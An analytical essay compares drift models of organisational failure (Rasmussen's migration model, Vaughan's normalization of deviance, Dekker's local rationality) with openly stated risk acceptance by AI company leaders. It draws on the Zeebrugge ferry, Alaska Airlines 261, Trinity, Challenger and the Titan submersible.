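# Openly stated risk acceptance by AI company leaders and drift models of organisational failure

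## How the migration model explains accidents

In safety science, a drift model explains disaster as gradual movement toward danger through many ordinary decisions. The main drift models come from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, the sociologist Diane Vaughan and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. The people they describe mostly do sensible things under pressure to save money and effort, and do not see how close they have come to disaster. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, seem to be a different case. Some of their leaders have publicly put the chance of catastrophe at figures such as 10 to 25 per cent, and have gone on building. It is not obvious how much a theory of accidents that people do not see coming can explain about companies whose leaders announce the risk in advance.

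Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, began by observing that written instructions cannot cover every local circumstance, so workers constantly depart from them, usually for good reasons. Civil servants can even strike without walking out, by following every rule. After an accident, an investigator will therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule by following established practice, and accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. On Rasmussen's reasoning, this figure is not very informative, because the same departures happen every day without an accident.

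Rasmussen looked instead at court reports on four disasters: the chemical accidents at Flixborough and Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. He concluded that each resulted from a systematic movement of the organisation's behaviour toward an accident, which he called migration, rather than from a coincidence of independent failures. He attributed this migration to pressure for cost-effectiveness in an aggressive, competitive environment. That description fits Chernobyl poorly, since it was a Soviet state plant, though other kinds of pressure may have had the same effect. Court reports also leave out organisations that faced the same pressures without having an accident, so the four cases cannot be used to estimate how often migration ends in one. Rasmussen did not think an accident was inevitable. He cites field studies of aircraft carriers whose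 crews stayed highly reliable under strain, which the researchers attributed to constant learning and self-organisation.

### The space, the boundaries and the gradients

Any job has fixed requirements but leaves people some choice in how to meet them. A ferry crew must load the cars and reach the other port, but can do so successfully in many ways. Rasmussen treats these choices as a space of possible behaviour. People settle on a position in it by their own criteria, such as workload, cost, the risk of failure and the joy of exploration.

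Three boundaries enclose the space. An organisation that crosses the boundary to economic failure cannot cover its costs. If it crosses the boundary to unacceptable workload, its staff cannot or will not keep up with the work. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, or the safety boundary for short. People who cross it lose control of the hazardous process, and an accident may follow if they cannot reverse the step.

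A gradient is a steady pressure that makes one direction of change easier than the others. Management normally supplies a cost gradient, which pushes behaviour away from economic failure. Workers find an effort gradient for themselves, which pushes behaviour away from excessive workload. Together, these pressures tend to move behaviour toward the remaining boundary, safety, even if nobody wants less of it. *Transgressing the boundaries*, an essay comparing Rasmussen with the safety researcher David Woods, adds that in this model organisations seldom reach the other two boundaries, because the natural pressure is away from them. That seems right, because a firm that loses money sees the loss in its accounts and an overworked crew complains, but nothing similar alerts anyone to a shrinking safety margin.

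Behaviour varies from day to day as local conditions change and people try small improvements. This variation reminded Rasmussen of Brownian movement, the random motion of molecules in a gas. It is also how people discover the gradients, as when someone tries a shortcut, finds that it saves ten minutes, and keeps it. Under steady pressure, the variation produces a systematic drift instead of scattering behaviour in every direction. Rasmussen hoped to describe an organisation without tracking any one decision, much as a physicist can describe a gas by its container and the forces on it without tracking any one molecule. *Going Solid*, a paper that applies his model to patient safety, treats the state of a whole organisation as a single operating point that moves continuously, and presents the model as a description of where operations go rather than a standard for where they should be.

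A counter-gradient is a pressure away from the safety boundary. Rasmussen's example is the safety campaign. He accepts that campaigns can maintain the safety margin, but only while they apply continuous pressure. The pressures they oppose come from the work itself and do not stop, so he thinks the struggle for a good safety culture never ends.

His diagram also contains a second safety boundary, drawn inside the real one, that shows where people perceive the limit to be. The gap between the two is the error margin. Rasmussen labels the perceived boundary as a result of the campaigns. People who have been through enough of them will stop short of the real limit. *Transgressing the boundaries* gives a different reason for the second boundary, which is that nobody knows exactly where the real limit lies. The two explanations are compatible, and together they make the margin seem fragile, because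 it depends on a belief about a limit that few people have tested. Rasmussen expected excessive margins to deteriorate under pressure in ways that nobody could predict.

Studies of road traffic provide some evidence for this sort of adaptation. Rasmussen cites findings that people's behaviour offset part of the intended gain from anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths. Other researchers had explained such findings by supposing that drivers keep their perceived risk constant. Rasmussen thought that drivers respond mainly to how the vehicle behaves as it nears the edge of control, and little to risk as an abstract quantity.

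### Layered defences and the Zeebrugge ferry

Engineers protect dangerous systems with several safeguards so that no single failure causes a disaster, an approach called defence in depth. But when somebody neglects one safeguard, the others still hold, so nothing visible happens and nobody learns that the protection has weakened. How far one person can safely go then depends on what people in other departments have done to the remaining safeguards, which that person cannot check. Where cost pressure dominates, Rasmussen expected all the safeguards to decay together, and investigators often remark afterwards that the accident had been waiting to happen.

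Rasmussen used the Zeebrugge ferry accident as his worked case. On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry bound for Dover, left the Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized four minutes after passing the outer harbour wall. According to the official British summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, 193 people died. Rasmussen drew a causal tree with branches for vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship. In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) re-examined the accident actor by actor, with notes from the court's report.

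The ship normally sailed between Dover and Calais, and both harbours could load its two car decks at once. Zeebrugge had only a single-level berth, so at high tide the crew had to flood ballast tanks to lower the bow until the ramp reached the upper deck. The forward tanks were not connected to the high-capacity pumps, and a chief engineer estimated that pumping took about half the normal passage time. On the day of the accident, the ship left port with its bow still about 0.8 metres low.

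The Zeebrugge crossing took four and a half hours, much longer than the Calais crossing, so the officers had more time to rest. The company therefore assigned a master and two deck officers, instead of the master, two chief officers and second officer it used on the Calais route. Regulations allowed this, but the company did not reorganise the work to suit the smaller team, and its standing orders still covered only the Calais crossing.

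Managers also pressed for the earliest possible departure and told staff in one memorandum that sailing late out of Zeebrugge "isn't on". A general instruction made the loading officer responsible for seeing the bow doors secure, but he was also in a hurry to reach the bridge, and over time officers had come to read the instruction as a duty to check that someone was at the controls. On 6 March the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his quarters. The bosun, the last man on the car deck, saw nobody at the doors and left, because closing them had never been part of his job. The captain's orders allowed him to assume that the ship was ready unless somebody reported otherwise, and nobody did. The captain accelerated to 18 knots, although the practice with a low bow was to keep the speed down, and the bow wave sent water onto the car deck.

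Most of this was ordinary. On at least five earlier occasions, one of the company's ships had gone to sea with a bow or stern door open. Managers knew of some of these and did not warn the other masters. The earlier ships presumably avoided an accident because other conditions, such as a lower speed or a higher bow, were in their favour, so each sailing looked like a small lapse rather than the loss of a layer of protection. Rasmussen and Svedung observe that in accidents of this kind the decisions are usually sound by local criteria, and that the decision-makers' activities often have no functional connection until the accident reveals one.

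Rasmussen's tree lists excess weight among the contributors, but the later notes record that overloading did not cause the capsize. The ship was about 250 tons heavier than her builders had estimated, and her lorries averaged 13 per cent over their stated load. People had also put several warnings in writing before the accident. The chief engineer had asked for high-capacity ballast pumps. Captains had complained of passenger numbers above the limit, and one had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Managers turned down the light and thought the engineer was exaggerating, and the court found that the director responsible had made no proper effort to solve the passenger problem. Rasmussen's claim that no decision-maker could see the complete picture holds up, but several saw part of it and reported it to people with the authority to act. The failure to see the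 danger at Zeebrugge therefore came partly from how managers handled warnings.

### The arithmetic of a shrinking margin

Rasmussen's diagram has no units, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose an organisation starts with a safety margin of 10 units. Each quarter, cost pressure removes 1 unit and safety work restores 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. The margin runs out in the 17th quarter, a little over four years from the start. If the safety work lapses after five quarters, perhaps because nothing has gone wrong, the organisation has 7 units left and loses a full unit every quarter, so the margin runs out at the end of the 12th quarter.

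| End of quarter | Margin if safety work continues | Margin if it lapses after quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.4 | – |
| 17 | gone | – |

Either decline would be hard to see from inside the organisation. Suppose the margin also varies at random around its trend, and this variation is independent from quarter to quarter and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units, more than three times the steady quarterly loss. Then, even while the safety work continues, a manager who compares this quarter with the last one will see a wider margin about four times in ten.

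The same variation makes the accident happen earlier. By the 14th quarter the trend has left only 1.6 units, which an ordinary bad quarter can use up. The first crossing comes before the 17th quarter about three times in four, and whatever went wrong in the quarter of the crossing will then look like the cause. The example is crude because it holds the pressures constant, whereas in a real organisation a near miss might frighten people into doing more safety work.

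It also assumes that somebody can measure the margin. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) explains why this remains difficult in software operations. Many useful signals there, including the remaining margin, are shares of a whole whose parts keep changing as engineers rebuild the system. Standard anomaly detection methods can then flag a safe trade-off as accumulating risk.

### What the model is for

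Safety engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events in which one component fails, then another, until somebody is hurt. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* credits Rasmussen with the theory that systems, which most engineers had thought of as static, move toward high risk under competitive and economic pressure. He argued that removing the "root cause" of an accident eliminates only one trigger, and that if the pressures remain, another will very likely set off the accident later. His remedies therefore focus more on the boundaries of safe operation than on individual errors.

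At Zeebrugge, waking the sleeping crewman would have prevented the accident on that sailing, but it would not have changed the timetable, the pumps or the rule that silence meant the ship was ready. An investigator using the migration model examines these conditions, which made it easy to leave port without checking the doors, and how little pressure there was to check them.

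## What drift theorists say about choice and awareness

Three assumptions about drift are separate: that nobody intends the accident, that nobody sees the safety boundary, and that nobody can pick out a single decision that led across it. The drift models are easily read as saying that nobody chooses the risk that ends in disaster, a reading that combines all three. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend does not intend a crash, but he knows he is taking a risk, and his passengers can say exactly when he took it.

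A company leader who publicly gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and carries on does not fit the assumption that nobody sees the boundary or knows it may be near, though he can still fit the assumption that nobody intends the accident. So it matters which of the three assumptions the drift theorists need. They all assume that nobody intends the accident, but they differ on the other two, and Rasmussen is the least committed to the idea that people don't see the boundary.

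### Intent and the amoral calculator

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan argues against the amoral calculator model, in which managers break the law unless the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit. Some well-known cases support the model. The criminologist Gilbert Geis quoted executives in the heavy electrical equipment industry who said they had known their price-fixing was illegal and harmful. An internal Ford memo compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto, which had a dangerous flaw, with the expected cost of accidents, valuing a life at $200,000. The redesign would have cost far more than the accidents, and production went ahead.

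Vaughan complains that researchers have mostly assumed this kind of calculation without observing it. They know that firms under economic strain break the law more often, and they infer from this what the managers were thinking. Studies of actual decisions give the model little support. Peter Grabosky, for example, found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only 2 of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies. In surveys, researchers tell respondents that an act is a violation and spell out its costs and benefits, but managers at work seldom see these things so clearly. Grabosky's cases are weak evidence about private firms, and people who do calculate have good reason not to write it down. Still, anyone who claims to know what the managers were thinking seems to bear the burden of proof.

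Her own evidence comes from the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, the subject of her 1996 book. She used interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents to reconstruct how NASA and its contractor had assessed the shuttle's booster rockets since 1977. She concluded that the managers broke no rules, even where the official inquiry had said they did, and that nobody intended harm.

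Vaughan found a process she calls the normalization of deviance. When a booster came back damaged, the engineers first treated the damage as a sign of increased risk. They then analysed it, found and fixed a local cause, and reclassified the damage as acceptable. The next assessment started from that judgement. NASA's culture demanded attention to cost, schedule and procedure as well as technical rigour, and engineers who had followed every procedure felt assured that their assessment was correct. Senior officials depended on what the working engineers told them and did not correct the assessment. Vaughan attributes this to structural secrecy, the way hierarchy and the division of labour hide the work of one part of an organisation from the others.

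The engineers were aware of risk. NASA required them to judge every component an "Acceptable Risk" before a launch, so accepting risk was an official part of their job. Vaughan writes that history, culture and structure "blinded" people to harmful consequences, meaning that they expected their decisions to bring benefits rather than harm. She quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who complained that critics see "a taste for reckless adventure where there is only ignorance of risks". Neither description fits the booster engineers well, because they knew of a hazard, followed an approved procedure for judging it, and judged it wrongly.

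Vaughan accepts that amoral calculation happens, but suggests that the standard examples of it may also involve normalization. The executives Geis studied knew that price-fixing was illegal, but they were following the norms of their industry and so did not regard it as deviant. The criminologist Frank Cullen, who had studied the Pinto case, told her that Ford's officials may have thought their decision "simply good business".

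This is plausible, but it weakens the contrast between the two models. If Ford's officials wrote down the expected deaths, compared them with the cost of a redesign and thought doing so was normal, then normalization explains why the calculation felt acceptable, but it does not show that they failed to calculate. A group can come to treat a danger as normal while openly stating its size.

### Who sees the boundary

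In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker makes the strongest claims that people are unaware of drift. He writes that they often do not see it, and he explains their acts by local rationality, meaning that a decision made sense to the people who took it, given their goals and what they knew at that time and place. He also describes an imbalance in feedback. An airline can measure the benefit of an early arrival at once, but it is much harder to tell how much safety the crew gave up to achieve it. If the aircraft lands safely, people conclude that the decision was safe, and the next crew or manager departs a little further from the original standard.

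But even Dekker leaves some room for knowing choices. He says that when an organisation loosens an engineering limit, insiders often do not realise it. Sometimes they do, he says, and they judge the possible loss to be small compared with the immediate gain. He discusses such people only briefly, but they have noticed a risk, weighed it and accepted it, although they may have weighed it badly.

Rasmussen allows for much more choice and awareness. He wrote that commercial success in a competitive environment means exploiting the benefit of operating at the fringes of accepted practice, and that exploring the boundaries in critical situations necessarily risks crossing them. A firm could do this without understanding it or, equally, as a strategy. He lists the risk of failure among the criteria that guide how people choose to work, and they need some idea of that risk to use it as a criterion.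 He also lists the joy of exploration, which may well draw people toward a limit they know about.

He also gives analysts separate questions about commitment and awareness. On commitment, he asks whether decision-makers have the right priorities, for example whether management will pay to maintain the defences. He suspects that time horizons matter here, since those of markets, financial forecasts and personal careers differ from that of protection against major accidents. On awareness, he asks whether anything in daily work prompts people to consider the safety implications of what they do.

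A manager can therefore be committed to safety without knowing about the danger, or know about it and lack that commitment. Both kinds of manager can move toward the safety boundary, and they look the same on the migration diagram. But Rasmussen's favoured remedy, making the boundary visible and letting people learn to cope with it, mostly helps the first kind, because the second can already see the boundary.

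Studies of road traffic raise the same issue. The psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis holds that drivers keep their perceived risk constant, which implies that a driver has a level of risk he will put up with. Rasmussen suggests instead that drivers respond to the feel of the vehicle, which requires no thought about risk. He also cites the researcher Taylor, who observed that drivers try to keep their arousal constant and speed up when the road becomes too undemanding. Taylor concluded that accidents call for an analysis of reasons instead of causes. All three theories can account for a driver who goes faster with better brakes, so we can't tell from his speed whether he has accepted a risk.

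Research on health care goes furthest in treating departures from safe practice as deliberate. Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006), in *Violations and migrations in health care*, define violations as deliberate deviations from standard procedure. They point out that violations can be a sign of a very safe system, because people can only violate rules and defences that already exist. In the safest systems, violations may even become more frequent than errors. They think violations have good and bad sides, and that organisations cannot eliminate them and so should manage them.

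A later account of this work, *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, adds that team leaders and managers often think minor deviations help people work efficiently. It also says that staff under pressure may at first know that they are falling short of the recommended standard and that this may raise the risk to patients. They may return to good practice if the pressure eases, but the workaround becomes entrenched if it lasts. Presumably, staff think about the risk less as the workaround becomes routine. Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite (2018), in *‘Broken hospital windows’*, likewise read the research on migration as suggesting that violations and workarounds help to normalize unsafe practice in hospitals.

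Calling a violation "deliberate" does not show that the person thought it was risky. A nurse who skips a second check knows that she is skipping it, but she may believe that the check is pointless. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies based on staff self-reports, warns that staff may also violate a procedure unknowingly when they follow their pharmacy's normal practice, so two pharmacists could break the same rule in the same way with only one of them aware of it.

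### Finding the decision

Rasmussen holds that single decisions are hard to isolate. In his field studies, people doing familiar work rarely stopped to analyse a situation. They knew the available actions by heart and used only the information they needed to choose among them. This argument is convincing for ferry crews or control room operators, but less so for company directors considering an unusual investment, because the work is unfamiliar and the discussion is explicit and usually minuted.

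The main example in Dekker's paper is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in 2000. A nut moving along a large screw, called the jackscrew, adjusted the horizontal part of the tail, and the thread would wear away without regular grease. Over three decades, the interval between lubrications grew from about 300 flight hours to about 2,550.

| Year | Flight hours between lubrications | What changed |
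|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 | The manufacturer's first recommendation |
| 1985 | 700 | Lubrication at every second "B" check, a routine maintenance visit |
| 1987 | 1,000 | Longer interval between B checks |
| 1991 | 1,200 | Task now tied to "A" checks, whose interval grew |
| 1994 | 1,600 | Longer interval between A checks again |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | Limit of eight months, with no limit on flight hours |

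Dekker presents this as a slide by small steps, each of them rational to the people involved. That is fair to those people, but some of the steps were not very small. The 1985 interval was at least double the original recommendation, and the 1996 change added nearly 60 per cent and removed the limit on flight hours. The changes have dates, and committees, manufacturers and regulators helped set the maintenance standards behind them. An investigator can therefore isolate the decisions in this case quite easily, but cannot show that any one of them caused the crash, because the later ones built on the earlier ones and the thread wore down under all of them. The evidence supports this conclusion better than the stronger claim that there was no decision to find.

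In 1997 technicians in Oakland measured the play between the nut and the screw, which indicates how much thread has worn away, at exactly 0.040 inches, the maximum allowed. The rules did not make clear whether they should replace the parts at once, and Oakland had none in stock. Six days and several shift changes later, after a second and more favourable measurement, the airline released the aircraft. Nobody could see where the real safety limit lay, and the people involved probably did not think they were risking a crash, because measurements routinely varied widely and the aircraft was still within tolerance. But they knew the reading and the official limit, and they had an alternative.

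Vaughan's position is similar to the modest claim. She treats the launch of Challenger as one in a stream of decisions, each of which took the earlier ones as precedent. The launch decision is easy to identify, because NASA held a teleconference to make it, but she argues that the events of that evening alone can't explain it.

### Objections about power and design

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems. In the afterword to the 1999 edition, he criticised Vaughan's account for putting culture in the place of power. Describing everybody at NASA as sharing a set of beliefs makes it easy to forget that some people could set the schedule and others had to follow it.

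Vaughan had already partly answered this complaint in her 1998 article. She wrote that powerful elites had set up the tragedy, and named top NASA officials, Congress and the Administration. They had made cheap, routine flight a priority, handed much of the work to contractors, and allowed civilians on board to promote the agency. She objected that the popular story of calculating managers concealed these political decisions. But she held that the elites, too, meant no harm and saw their decisions as normal.

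Vaughan did not ignore power, but Perrow's complaint still has some force, because her article gives far less evidence about what the elites knew than about what the booster engineers knew. The elites may have meant no harm and still preferred not to ask about the risks. Structural secrecy makes their motives harder to judge, since the people with the most authority at NASA had the least direct knowledge of the boosters, and the engineers who knew the boosters best could not change the budget. The case therefore tells us little about a person with both the knowledge and the authority.

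The safety researcher John Stoop argues for abandoning the idea of drift. In *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018), he says that people who explain an accident by drift are comparing how operators or managers made decisions with a predefined rational, optimal way of making them. He calls drift a mystifying construct that leaves out democratic participation, engineering design and the socio-economic drivers of optimisation.

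The point about a predefined optimum does not fit Rasmussen, who rejected written instructions as a standard for judging behaviour and put cost pressure at the centre of his model. It fits Dekker better. He measures drift at Alaska Airlines by the distance from the manufacturer's original interval, but the manufacturer did not understand the jackscrew very well either. Within a year of the aircraft type entering service, operators reported much more thread wear than the manufacturer had predicted. A lengthening interval shows that practice changed, but someone still has to establish how much grease the screw needed.

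The same accident also illustrates Stoop's point about design. The earlier DC-8 had two jackscrews. The later design had one, with a tube running through it as a backup, and on flight 261 both failed. Engineers chose this design, which depended heavily on maintenance, long before anyone extended a maintenance interval. An account that begins with the extended intervals can easily treat that choice as background.

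Both objections concern how the migration diagram treats cost pressure, which it shows as a force acting on behaviour. That is reasonable for a mechanic or a bosun, but Rasmussen himself says that management normally supplies the cost gradient. Directors face pressure from competitors and investors, but they also decide how much of it to pass on. The more senior people are, the less natural it seems to describe the pressure as something that merely happens to them.

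### The shrinking margin with a gauge

In the earlier invented example, nobody in the organisation could measure its shrinking safety margin. Suppose now that its director has an accurate gauge, and that she reads 10, then 9.4, then 8.8 in successive quarters. She could hold the margin steady by raising the safety work from 0.4 to 1 unit a quarter, but each quarter she chooses not to because she thinks the money is better spent on keeping up with a rival.

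The margin follows the same path as before, whether or not anybody is watching it. At the end of the tenth quarter it is 4 units. With the same random variation as in the earlier example, the organisation has about a 2 per cent chance of crossing the boundary in that quarter. By the 14th quarter the margin is down to 1.6 units and the chance is about 21 per cent. Both directors are exposed to these odds, but only the one with the gauge has accepted them. An outsider who has only a perfect record of the margin cannot tell whether the director had the gauge.

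Knowing about a risk is also not enough to show that someone chose it. A safety officer might read the same gauge every quarter but have no power over the budget. The organisation would again follow the same path, yet it would be odd to say that the officer had chosen the risk.

The directors would respond differently to new information. If the director who had no gauge gets one and restores the safety work, the margin had probably kept shrinking because of her ignorance. If she looks at the gauge and carries on, there was another cause. Outsiders can rarely run this experiment, but a warning comes close to it. Written warnings before the Zeebrugge accident told managers about some of the danger. But managers thought one of the people who wrote them was exaggerating, and people don't gain knowledge of a risk from a warning they disbelieve.

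Showing that somebody chose a risk therefore requires evidence that they believed the danger was real, could have done something else, and had reasons for going on. Vaughan cites the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who argued that people often supply the rationale for a decision afterwards to justify it. So what somebody said about a risk before the outcome was known is better evidence than what they remember later, although people who speak publicly about the dangers of their own work may have other motives for doing so.

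## Risk accepted knowingly at Trinity, on the Space Shuttle and on the Titan submersible

Three well-documented cases suggest that an organisation can accept a risk openly and still drift toward an accident, so a signed acceptance of the risk is not evidence against drift. Before the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and satisfied themselves that it would not. NASA's managers accepted damage to the space shuttle's booster seals in writing, flight after flight, until Challenger broke up in 1986. Stockton Rush, who ran the company that built the Titan submersible, argued in public that people can care too much about safety, and died in the Titan in 2023 with four others. The physicists kept to their standard, but standards slipped at NASA and at Rush's company even though the people in charge had said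 openly that they were taking risks.

### Trinity and the burning atmosphere

At Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the laboratory, was alarmed and took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

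The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later worked out the problem in detail in report LA-602. A nuclear fire can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation, so they compared the two rates. Where they did not know a quantity, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough. Even so, the losses were always greater than the gains. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan printed with the interview, notes that the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at its lowest, which the three physicists found a little uncomfortable. For the fire to spread, fusion would have had to release energy 60 per cent faster than their worst-case assumption allowed, and the air would have had to reach many tens of billions of degrees, hotter than any bomb they were contemplating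 could make it.

LA-602 dates from 1946, after the test, so it cannot show by itself what anyone knew in July 1945. Bethe said in 1991 that it had been absolutely clear before Trinity that the atmosphere would not ignite, and that he never thought of it while watching the explosion. Enrico Fermi took bets that day on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the question and was playing down how much work and lingering concern there had been. Bethe's article (1946), written eight months after the test, is probably better evidence. He put the temperature of the air around a bomb at about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star, where even the most likely reactions take millions of years. He concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins".

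The best-known figure dates from 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had resolved to stop if the chance of destroying the world was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly smaller. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* repeats his reported reason, that it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Some later accounts, including Horgan's, give the threshold as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

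In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce Compton's figure. LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability and nothing from which to derive one. Kent still thinks Compton probably made the remark, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck, although her article made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. According to Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe replied to a 1975 article that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, however, Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe also said in 1991 that Compton had not seen either Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's.

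It seems most likely that Compton had some such limit in mind, or later believed he had, and that nobody calculated a probability to compare with it. Three in a million would then be the most risk he would accept, while the physicists themselves thought there was no real risk. He also spoke 14 years after the test, when it was easy to remember having had a rule. But the rule as Buck reports it is unusually clear. It sets a level of risk at which he would stop, even though stopping would be terrible if it might let Germany get the bomb first.

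Compton and Oppenheimer could press for a halt. Everyone on Earth was exposed to the risk, and almost no one knew that the project existed.

The physicists kept to their standard as the bombs grew. Bethe wrote in 1946 that any improved bomb would need its own detailed study before a test. In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to redo the calculation from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory checked it again in the 1970s and found that a runaway reaction would require a weapon of 200 million megatons and an ocean with 20 times its actual amount of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily. Neither Bethe nor Teller seems to have assumed that a bigger bomb would be safe because the atmosphere had survived in 1945.

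This makes Trinity a poor example of people gambling with the world, although it is often described as one. The scientists had a specific mechanism to worry about, and enough established physics to rule it out. But the project went ahead even though it was also creating another danger, for which no one could calculate a safety factor. In the same article, Bethe wrote that there was an "immeasurably greater danger" of nations going to war with atomic weapons before they learned to settle their differences.

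### Challenger and the waivers

NASA accepted risk much more formally, requiring a judgement before every launch that the risk was acceptable. On Challenger, a joint between two segments of a solid rocket booster failed. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed the joint against hot gas. The designers had not expected the gas to touch the rings, but it had partly eroded them in some boosters recovered from earlier flights.

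According to the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, NASA reclassified the booster joint in late 1982 as one without a reliable backup, meaning that a single failed seal could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. In 1983 managers waived the rule that required a backup. In 1985, after gas had burned through a primary ring in another of the booster's joints, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem is resolved. The manager of the booster project then waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

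NASA documented each of these steps, and each relaxed the standard further. The original standard was that the rings should not erode. NASA then accepted erosion because there was a second ring behind the first, and continued to accept it after deciding that the second ring might not seal. Waivers were meant for exceptions, but managers renewed them for every flight until they became normal procedure. The normalization of deviance that Vaughan described therefore happened largely in NASA's paperwork.

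The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any given flight. Working engineers put the risk near 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman found no sound basis for management's figure.

All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last had returned safely, but this was only slight evidence for management's figure over the engineers'. A run of 24 safe flights would happen about 79 per cent of the time if the engineers were right (0.99 to the power of 24), and almost every time if management was right. The run must have felt like much stronger evidence than it was. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

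Feynman also objected to how NASA used the term "safety factor". On one flight, a ring had eroded a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, and people at NASA called this a safety factor of three. But the rings were not meant to erode, and nobody could say why the erosion had gone that far and no further. The Los Alamos physicists had reached their lower ratio of 1.6 in LA-602 by exaggerating every danger they were unsure of, while NASA based its figure on measurements of damage it did not understand.

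On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and the rings might not seal in the cold. Managers could have waited for a warmer day, but they overruled the engineers. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that the burden of proof had been reversed by then, so that engineers had to show that a flight was unsafe rather than safe. The crew, which included a schoolteacher, knew that spaceflight was dangerous but apparently not that engineers were arguing about the seals.

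NASA's managers had therefore explicitly accepted a risk and also drifted. They could do both because they acknowledged the risk but underestimated its size. A manager who signs a waiver believing that the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 has not agreed to a chance of 1 in 100, even though the form would be the same.

### The Titan and its warning data

Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, spoke about risk much more freely than anyone at NASA. In 2019 he told *Smithsonian* magazine that regulations had made the commercial submersible industry "obscenely safe" but had also stopped it from innovating. In a 2022 interview with the CBS correspondent David Pogue, he said that at some point safety is "pure waste", and that whether to take a risk depends on the reward. He boasted elsewhere of breaking a rule by building a hull from carbon fibre and titanium. He did not estimate the chance of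 hull failure in any of these remarks.

The Titan failed on 18 June 2023, on the way down to the wreck of the Titanic, with OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, as pilot. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), describes how the company handled warnings over more than five years. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, reported "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" in the ends of the first carbon fibre hull, meaning that layers of the material were separating and had voids in them. Rush recorded their conversation about Lochridge's findings, in which he said that Lochridge plainly had serious concerns about the vessel's safety at "the very fundamental level". Four days later the company dismissed Lochridge. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate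 sued him, and he dropped the complaint.

OceanGate acted on some signs of trouble. It condemned the Titan's first hull in about 2019 and built a new one in 2020. It also fitted the submersible with acoustic sensors and strain gauges meant to detect damage in time. On 15 July 2022, during the Titan's 80th dive, the people on board heard a loud bang. The acoustic sensors recorded a burst of noise, and readings from some strain gauges jumped.

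A sound hull deforms in proportion to the pressure on it, so a graph of strain against depth should be a straight line. NTSB investigators drew this graph from OceanGate's data. Up to dive 80 the line was straight, but on the next three dives it bent at shallow depths, and they concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated. OceanGate had plotted strain and depth side by side against time, which made the change much harder to spot. The investigators found that the company therefore didn't know that the hull was damaged and that the Titan needed to be taken out of service at once. The hull suffered further damage, of unknown origin, sometime after dive 82, and the Titan imploded on dive 88.

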